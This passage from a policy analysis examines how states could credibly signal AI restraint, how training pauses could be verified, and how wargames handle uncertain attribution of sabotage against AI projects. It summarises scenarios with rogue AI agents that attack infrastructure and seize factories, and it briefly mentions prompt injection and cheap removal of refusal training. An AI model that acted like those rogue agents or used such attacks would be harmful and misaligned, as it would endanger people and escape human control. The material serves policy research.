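Sunk costs do not show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state that has paid 50 still prefers trampling, which leaves it with 50, to keeping its word, which leaves it with 10. Raising the cost does not help either. A restrained state would pay at most 60 to avoid being attacked, while an aggressive one would pay up to 100 because it expects to gain more if it is left alone. This reverses the usual contest of resolve, in which the honest state values the prize more than the bluffer does and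 can outspend it. Patell and Guest conclude that an aggressive state would always copy the signal and wait for its chance.

Installment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest use the example of paying researchers to make AI models follow a published specification (a document describing how a model should behave) that includes respect for other countries' sovereignty. Some of that spending is a sunk cost and some continues in installments. But developers already want obedient models, so a rival may conclude that they would have spent the money anyway.

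Tying hands works in the table because the penalty makes breaking the promise worse than keeping it for both aggressive and restrained states, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. But the penalty might no longer exist when it was needed. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. If dominance shrank the penalty from 50 to 10, an aggressive state would get 90 by breaking its word. Patell and Guest do expect some penalty to remain, since a state might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they think it is probably too small to make the promise believable by itself.

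A reducible cost relies on a deposit instead of an audience. The United States could place money or other assets in escrow with an independent party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. In the example, any deposit above 40 is enough. If AI raised the payoff from trampling to 500, the deposit would have to exceed 440.

The refund date is a problem because an aggressive state could wait for its refund and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest one solution in which the United States keeps many AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely. The chips would never need to be returned, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive state might also take its deposit back by force. If it had an even chance of succeeding, the deposit in the example would have to exceed 80. The party holding the deposit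 could lower those odds by destroying it at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike two places at once.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but they acknowledge that escrow is far outside normal policy. Few governments would want to explain to voters why half of the country's best chips were being held abroad as collateral.

### How much belief is enough

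Patell and Guest think none of these measures would fully reassure a rival that is certain the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. A real rival would probably be less sure. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to gain one, or that it would use one to trample anyone.

Suppose the rival estimates the three chances at 30, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming that the previous condition holds. Multiplied together, they give a 6 percent chance of being trampled. If the rival would attack only when that chance exceeds 5 percent, the United States can prevent a war by reducing the last figure from 40 to 30 percent, which lowers the overall chance to 4.5 percent. A combination of imperfect measures, such as diplomacy, a specification and a law giving Congress more say over first strikes, might achieve that.

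The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case it needs reassurance only until it does. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint deserves consideration alongside other strategies, though they don't claim it is the best one. Their argument is stronger for a worried rival than for a convinced one, and the players in RAND's 1986 games suggest that leaders in a crisis can be quite convinced.

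### Checking a halt

A rival checking on American AI would have to confirm that the powerful systems it knows about are harmless to it and that there are no others. Patell and Guest say both are hard to verify. A pause poses a simpler version of the same problem, because the rival must find out whether the known run has stopped and whether another is under way elsewhere.

The least intrusive check on a known data center is a meter on its power supply, which reveals almost nothing about the model. But a company that has stopped training may still use the same chips to answer customers' questions, so the data center would keep drawing power. Inspectors would need to look at the software or the traffic between chips to tell the two kinds of work apart. They might then learn how to build a better model or break into the company's current one, so a company that fears theft has good reason to keep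 them out.

The two sides could instead exchange training logs and advance notices of pauses. Each would control what it revealed, but the other could therefore suspect forgery. Genuine logs might also give away useful methods.

Inspection devices built into chips could in principle verify narrow claims without exposing everything else. Patell and Guest discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would limit what a chip can be used for, but the technology might take several years to develop. An owner would also worry that a saboteur could exploit a device able to restrict its chips, while the rival would worry about tampering.

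Finding undeclared projects is harder, because it might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout a country to rule out secret data centers. The resulting register would also help an attacker choose targets. Any reporting threshold would create the same temptation as the 13,000-troop rule, since a developer might divide its work into runs just below the limit.

Even a thorough check soon goes out of date. A company that has kept its last checkpoint can restart a training run in minutes, whereas a bomber force takes time to return to alert. A promise about a model's behavior is similarly fragile, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. Inspectors would have to stay, or keep coming back, for as long as the reassurance was supposed to last.

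### Promises on both sides

Mazarr recommends mutual promises between the United States and China. The United States could state in its official doctrine that it will not preempt China's AI progress, be open about its posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr grants that they trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but sees the promises as a base for further measures.

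A state could sign a halt agreement, let inspectors into its declared sites and secretly carry on elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how quickly AI can transform the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. If so, a state that cheated would gain only a modest lead before others noticed and could respond. But if a few months of undetected work could produce a decisive advantage, a rival might not accept even a small chance of cheating.

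Automatic penalties could make cheating less attractive. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a participant could report a serious breach and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. An AI agreement could similarly lock or degrade valuable assets. But the harsher the penalty, the more damage a false alarm or planted evidence could do.

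Mazarr's pledges are also hard to reconcile with the resilience at the center of the same proposal. To protect American AI from attack, Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of it. A hidden reserve data center would help a project survive sabotage, but a rival who discovered it during a pause could reasonably think the work had moved there. The owner could avoid this suspicion by declaring the site in advance, but would then have to defend it without the protection of secrecy.

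## What players do when the attacker is unknown

No government has yet had to decide in public how to respond to a stalled training run that might be sabotage, so the best evidence of what officials would do comes from exercises. In most recent exercises, a single team represents a government, learns of a disaster, and recommends a response. This can show how people reason about an unknown attacker, but not how a rival would interpret a hidden move, because nobody plays the rival.

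### Twenty-six deaths and no culprit

By October 2025, RAND had run its "Day After" AGI exercises 52 times with nine different scenarios, according to Girven, one of the organizers. Players had spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours in them, or about 13 or 14 people per two-hour session.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. (RAND uses the same main title for its reports on other scenarios.) The players form the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion.

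In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president.

The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have since spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

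RAND ran the scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In every run, players argued about who was responsible, because they wanted to do very different things depending on the answer:

| Suspected culprit | What players wanted to do | China's part in the response |
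|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players therefore also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

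A company with a stalled training run has similar options. It can store a clean checkpoint offline, change its passwords, repeat part of the run on other machines or isolate a data center. It can do all of this without naming a culprit, but not every step is fully "no-regret". Isolating a data center hurts its customers even if investigators later find nothing wrong there.

Uncertainty did not always make the players cautious. They worried that more attacks might follow, and said this would push them toward more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. A government might therefore avoid accusing anyone while taking drastic steps at home.

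After the players learned who was responsible, they still didn't know what the attacker wanted. They asked for an analysis of the AI agents' motives and for a way to tell whether an attack by an agent was deliberate or accidental. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a back channel to China, which had been a suspect a week earlier.

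### When the script solves the case

The scenario's designers decided in advance that the intelligence agencies would identify the attacker within a week. The players could not speed up the investigation, spoil it or draw a false conclusion that lasted. There was no opposing team, so they also had nobody to act against in secret.

This makes patience look better than it might be. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that China launched an attack. The right response gains 10 points and the wrong one loses 15, so acting at once gains 2.5 points on average. Waiting a week loses 2 points because the damage continues. If investigators are certain to identify the culprit by then, waiting gains 8 points overall. If they have only a 10 percent chance, and the government otherwise acts on its original suspicion, waiting gains an average of 1.25 points, which is worse than acting now. The government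 should wait only if the chance of an answer is above about 27 percent. Players in Robot Insurgency never had to estimate that chance.

Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs might be able to analyze and attribute the attack quickly. Some runs in which the investigators never identify the attacker would be at least as useful.

Other RAND scenarios involve different kinds of uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Players first hear from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. An American company then says that it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support. The players have to judge whether such technical claims are true and, if so, how much time they have.

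Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended hindering its progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety preferred to seek an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead. A real attempt to hinder the Chinese project might well be secret, but the exercise had no Chinese team, so it couldn't show whether China would notice the attempt or blame it on somebody else.

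*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis game, run ten times with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. This is a good setting for a game about hidden acts, provided that the players do not know at the start that the release was an accident.

### Does doubt hold players back?

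In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, with results from three games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. The researchers wanted to know whether deaths would lead officials to consider stronger responses, including military force. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet-level officials. Each game had a different attacker, and at the end the researchers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

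| Suspected attacker and target | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution | Players who said "at war" | Uses of the word "kinetic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, electrical grid | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 | 2 |
| China, Chicago water plant | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 | 6 |
| Iran, Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 | 20 |

("Kinetic" is military jargon for physical force, such as a missile strike.)

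Players became more willing to use force as attribution became clearer, but the table cannot show that clearer attribution was the cause. Deaths also rose at the same time. A player might have favored bombing Iran because the evidence was good, because thousands of Americans had died, or because Iran is much weaker than Russia or China and could not do much in return. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and want to test each factor separately.

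The players' comments are better evidence that doubt mattered. In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another suspected activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to wait, partly because they didn't see how they could ask allies to support retaliation on such weak evidence. Others feared that waiting would encourage Moscow, and one said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." Another described the dilemma as needing both to stall for time and to act forcefully.

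The technical evidence was also weak in the China game, but players worried less about it because China was blockading Taiwan and the incident at the water plant seemed to fit the same plan. Officials would probably reason the same way if a training run stalled during a Taiwan crisis, which would give a third country a good opportunity to sabotage the run and let China take the blame.

The researchers were surprised that players did not ask what the attacker had intended. When asked about it, most players in all three games said that it didn't matter. One player in the Iran game wanted to deal with results and change Iran's assessment of the risks. A government that hopes to send a message through limited damage may therefore fail, because the victim may look only at the damage. However, one player in the Russia game thought Moscow had deliberately chosen an aggressive option short of a world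 war, and others debated whether the United States should accept that distinction.

The published scenarios also contain a possible flaw. The Russian scenario states that Russian military intelligence officers triggered the malware before it lists what the policymakers know. If players read the whole text, they knew who the attacker was and had to pretend they didn't. Ten people can pretend conscientiously and still feel less doubt than officials who really don't know.

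*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger study, a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some knew that their own systems might be vulnerable. Fear of such vulnerabilities gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but teams with the cyber weapon tended to overestimate its power, which encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate decisions or delegate them in advance, which creates a risk of accidental war.

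The study was about hidden access to weapons systems, so it doesn't directly show whether a government would retaliate less against an unidentified attacker. But it suggests that people running an AI crisis game should watch the saboteur as closely as the victim, because a team that believes it can stop a rival's training run at will may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Doubt about a rival's technology may sometimes have little effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomized crisis games from 2023 in which uncertainty about a rival's AI capabilities had no observable effect on players' strategy.

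### Responses that people can see

The players in CSIS's three cyber games disagreed about whether the American public needed to see a sharp response. One wanted something physical and visible because he or she thought a cyber or covert operation would not reassure anyone, since "Nobody's gonna know about it." Others worried about escalation. In the Russia game, one objected that moving forces into the region just to send a signal was not worth the risk of miscalculation.

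All three groups thought the United States should respond with cyber operations at a minimum, but doubted that these would deter future attacks. They also learned that few such operations were ready to use. A cyber expert in the Russia game estimated that preparing one would take weeks. A cabinet that wants to act the same day may therefore choose sanctions or troop movements, even if a quiet reply would suit the situation better.

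In the games' scenarios, people were freezing at home or drinking poisoned water, and the president had to be seen responding. Players may prefer visible responses less strongly after a hidden attack on an AI company, but the published results from these games don't cover that case.

### Games with a live opponent

In July 2026, CSIS ran a game with an opponent that could respond to the players. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the result.

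The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved digital or AI systems, such as logistics software. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. As the lawmakers adjusted their defenses, it looked for what they had left exposed. By the third move it was attacking the data and software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Defense One (2026) reports that the final scenario involved prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions.

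This game comes closest to data poisoning because the agent stopped trying to close ports and instead tried to make the Americans move the wrong cargo. CSIS argues that such attacks would let Beijing slow an American mobilization while preserving ambiguity. But the lawmakers knew they were playing against Beijing, so the game could show where a capable attacker would strike but not whether the victim would recognize the attack or blame the right country.

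Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to develop very advanced AI, gives players more freedom to hide what they do. Usually, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either choice secret, in which case the facilitator works out the result privately. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours.

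Players used this secrecy constantly. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among their most common moves. For example, a Chinese team might break into an American company's network, watch its research and copy the results. Governments also bribed employees and sabotaged research. Teams publicly condemned unethical behavior while secretly engaging in it. Late in a game, the side losing the race often attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

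The game also lets teams secretly break an agreement. If the teams sign a treaty to slow AI development, the facilitator privately asks each team whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification. Few games produced such a treaty, but in those that did, at least one team usually cheated.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that teams have to build up military forces in public but can often build up cyber forces in secret, which can be more destabilizing. Players also seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military attacks. This supports the idea that officials would be more willing to sabotage an AI project than to bomb it, although the players' attitude may partly reflect game rules that made cyber operations easy to order.

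The game nearly tests how a victim interprets a hidden act, since a victim may not know about the theft. But the recurring patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list do not include a team struggling to decide whether a setback was sabotage or bad luck. The accounts of RAND's Cold War games do not include this either.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs a game based on that scenario. MIRI reports that American and Chinese teams in the game commonly sabotaged each other in secret. In both this game and Intelligence Rising, players who can hide an attack on a rival's AI project often do so.

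| Exercise | Can players act against a rival in secret? | Who decides what comes to light? | Can an act stay undiscovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | No, there is no rival team | The script | No, the script reveals the attack and then the culprit |
| Two Moonshots | No, there is no rival team | The script | Not part of the exercise |
| CSIS's three cyber games | No, there is no rival team | The script | The attack cannot, but the culprit can remain uncertain |
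| Red Kraken | Each side allocates tokens against a known opponent | CSIS does not say | CSIS does not say |
| Intelligence Rising | Yes | The facilitator | Yes |

### Small groups and missing records

All of these exercises used small groups of players who were selected by the organizers or had sought out the game. RAND looked for people with relevant experience in government or research. The four Robot Insurgency groups were also quite different. The third had 12 players, nine of them junior analysts, while the fourth had 11, all current or former officials. If those two groups had disagreed, it would have been hard to tell whether experience, personality or chance was responsible. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

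Intelligence Rising attracted people already interested in AI. At least 39 of its 43 games included players with expert knowledge or training in the field, and most participants came through the organizers' own networks. Such players know what model weights are and why someone would steal them, so they might think of that possibility sooner than a real cabinet would.

The records are a bigger problem for studying hidden acts. Intelligence Rising's facilitators completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on these forms, some reports to clients, and the memories of three facilitators who had also helped design the game. When they call something "common", they therefore mean common in their experience. Readers can't calculate from the paper how many thefts players attempted, how many succeeded, or how many the victims noticed.

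RAND's notetakers recorded discussions to identify the issues and capabilities that mattered to players. That suits RAND's purpose, but readers cannot tell how many players suspected China after the first turn or whether those players changed their minds before the second. CSIS counted its players' answers to the question about war. This makes its results easier to assess, even though its groups were smaller.

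A full log would list every secret order, its result, and what each team learned about it and when. Without one, people who write about a game will probably remember the dramatic discoveries better than the thefts that nobody noticed.

### What a better game needs

The umpires need to keep separate records of what happened and what each team believes. For the second, each player would privately write down, before discussing a decision, how likely it is that the event was deliberate, who was most likely responsible, and what that party wanted. Researchers could then distinguish a team that held back because it was unsure of the culprit from one that was sure but afraid.

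In Tantalus, a cyber deterrence game described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, players choose an initial action and then receive any deterrent threats from other players. In an AI game, a team could similarly write down its intended response, receive new evidence, and then make its decision. Comparing the intended response with the decision would show how much the evidence mattered.

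Games also need to include innocent faults. In most recent exercises, the players meet because of an attack, so they do not seriously consider that nothing hostile may have happened. In the 1950s, RAND's social scientists had a Committee on Nature to supply misfortunes in their games. A modern control team could draw faults from a deck of cards and base their frequency on failure records published by companies such as Meta.

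Investigators should report their findings as probabilities. If an agency says it has "low confidence," one official may take that to mean a 20 percent chance and another a 50 percent chance, and they may then argue about policy when their disagreement is about the number. The person who writes the estimate should see only the evidence, because someone who knows who the attacker is will find it hard not to hint at it.

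The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) explains that the game's designers told players who was behind every attack, giving up realism to focus on their research question. That was sensible for studying how companies and the Navy would work together, but a game about deniable acts has to leave players unsure who the attacker is, because that uncertainty is its subject.

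Discoveries should also come late, and sometimes not at all. If the victim has a 25 percent chance of discovering a theft in each turn, the theft will still be secret after four turns in about 32 percent of games. The organizers would have to accept that a team may finish the game thinking that nothing happened to it, at least until the discussion afterwards.

Finally, the game needs players for a third country with its own reasons to steal or sabotage, and for the AI company, which will know about a stall before its government does. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals misused an AI model that the players' own government had funded. The officials depended on what the developer chose to tell them about the model's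 risks. They had also not agreed beforehand on what counted as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

### One turn with a stalled run

In this invented turn, Blue plays the American government, Red plays the Chinese government, and Green plays a smaller country with its own AI program. A fourth team plays an American company that is six weeks into a large training run.

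1. **Secret orders.** Red orders its hackers to slow the run by changing a setting in the training software. Green tells an employee it has recruited to copy the model's weights. Blue and the company order nothing unusual.
2. **Faults.** Before reading the orders, control draws a card from a deck in which one card in five is a stall. The card says that a batch of defective chips has stopped the model from improving.
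3. **Results.** Control rolls dice for the two operations. Red's hackers change the setting and leave, but a routine update restores it an hour later, so the change has no effect. Green's recruit copies the weights and leaves a record of a login at three in the morning.
4. **Evidence.** Control tells the company team about the stall and the login. The team spends three days of game time looking for a fault before it tells Blue.
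5. **Estimate.** An analyst who has not seen control's record advises Blue. The analyst assumes that saboteurs attack 10 percent of large runs during a crisis, so the stall puts the chance of sabotage at 33 percent, as in the earlier stalled-run example. A strange login is four times as likely after sabotage as after an innocent stall, which raises the chance to 67 percent. If there was sabotage, the analyst thinks Red was responsible with a probability of 60 percent, so Red's overall chance of guilt is 40 percent.
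6. **Decision.** Blue's players write down their own estimates and then agree on a move. They ask the company to repeat part of the run on other machines and send Red a private warning.
7. **Briefings.** Red receives the warning and an intelligence report that the run has stalled. Green hears only a rumor of trouble at the company.

Control's records now look like this:

| Event | What happened | What Blue believes | What Red believes | What Green believes |
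|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stall | Defective chips caused it | Somebody probably caused it, possibly Red | Its hackers caused it | The company has some problem |
| Red's attack | It had no effect | It may have caused the stall | It worked | Nothing, having heard nothing of it |
| The login | Green's recruit was copying weights | It was part of the sabotage | Nothing, having heard nothing of it | Nobody has noticed it |

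Nobody knows everything that happened, including the team that ordered the sabotage. Blue's warning makes Red more confident that its attack worked. In the next turn, Red might offer to leave the company alone in return for a concession, and the two governments would then be bargaining over damage that neither caused.

In the second turn, the repeated training goes well on the other machines. If that result is three times as likely after an innocent stall as after sabotage, the chance of sabotage falls from 67 to 40 percent. In the third turn, the company discovers the theft. The theft explains the login, so the login no longer counts as evidence of sabotage, and the chance of sabotage falls to about 14 percent. The chance that Red caused the stall is then about 9 percent.

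Researchers could compare Blue's behavior at 40 percent in the first turn with its behavior at 9 percent in the third. If Blue's players had already punished Red, researchers could see whether they apologized, kept quiet, or looked for reasons to think they had been right. The players might find such a reason, because Red did attack the run in this game. None of the recent single-team exercises could produce that situation.

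### More work and less comparable results

This turn is a lot of work for the umpires, who have to judge two secret operations, draw a fault, write a different briefing for each team, and keep track of what everyone knows. The table has three events and four columns of information, or 12 entries. A game with four such turns would have 48, and a new discovery in the last turn could change entries from the first. In the Cold War games that Jones described, control already needed three or four hours to prepare each new turn, while RAND's AGI exercises last two hours in total.

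An AI model could write the analyst's estimate from the evidence alone, or play Green when there are too few people. CSIS wants Congress to encourage games with AI agents across the US government. But if one model invents the fault, judges the sabotage and estimates the culprit, it could make the same mistake in all three tasks, so people would still need to check its decisions. An AI player's choices would also be poor evidence of what human officials would do.

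A more detailed game depends more on the umpires' guesses. In the sample turn, they assume that 20 percent of unsabotaged runs stall. If they had chosen 5 percent, the same stall and login would have put the chance of sabotage at 89 percent instead of 67. Blue might have retaliated, and its players might have gone home believing that stalls usually mean sabotage. Levine's worry about invented history applies here, since players may remember the designers' numbers as facts. Organizers could reduce the risk by publishing their assumptions and running the game with different ones.

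Using chance also has a drawback, as Jones warned. Experience with Intelligence Rising suggests that players will tolerate dice, since its facilitators used them to decide the outcomes of attacks and even the fate of humanity. But players should know beforehand that accidents can happen, or they may treat the first one as a trick.

The results would also be harder to compare. If one group draws a chip failure and another does not, they are playing different games by the second turn. Researchers could give every group the same first turn and vary only one thing, such as the stated likelihood that Red is guilty, which could be 40 percent for half of the groups and 80 percent for the other half. The first turn would give comparable data. Later turns could differ from group to group and would show how mistakes develop.

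Even this requires many games. Harding and colleagues propose 30 to 40 to test the effects of deaths, the adversary's strength, how clear the attribution is, and whether cyber experts are involved. If each factor had two settings, there would be 16 combinations, with only two or three games for each. The researchers could still compare all the games with clear attribution to those without it. Suppose 14 of 20 groups retaliated when the attribution was clear and 8 of 20 when it was not. If attribution had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

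Organizers who cannot run a full game could make a smaller change to exercises like Robot Insurgency by writing several versions of the second turn and choosing one at random after the players finish the first. Investigators would blame a rogue AI in one version, blame China in another, find a technical fault in a third, and still have no answer in a fourth. The exercise would still take two hours and need only one team, but players could no longer assume that the second turn would identify the attacker.
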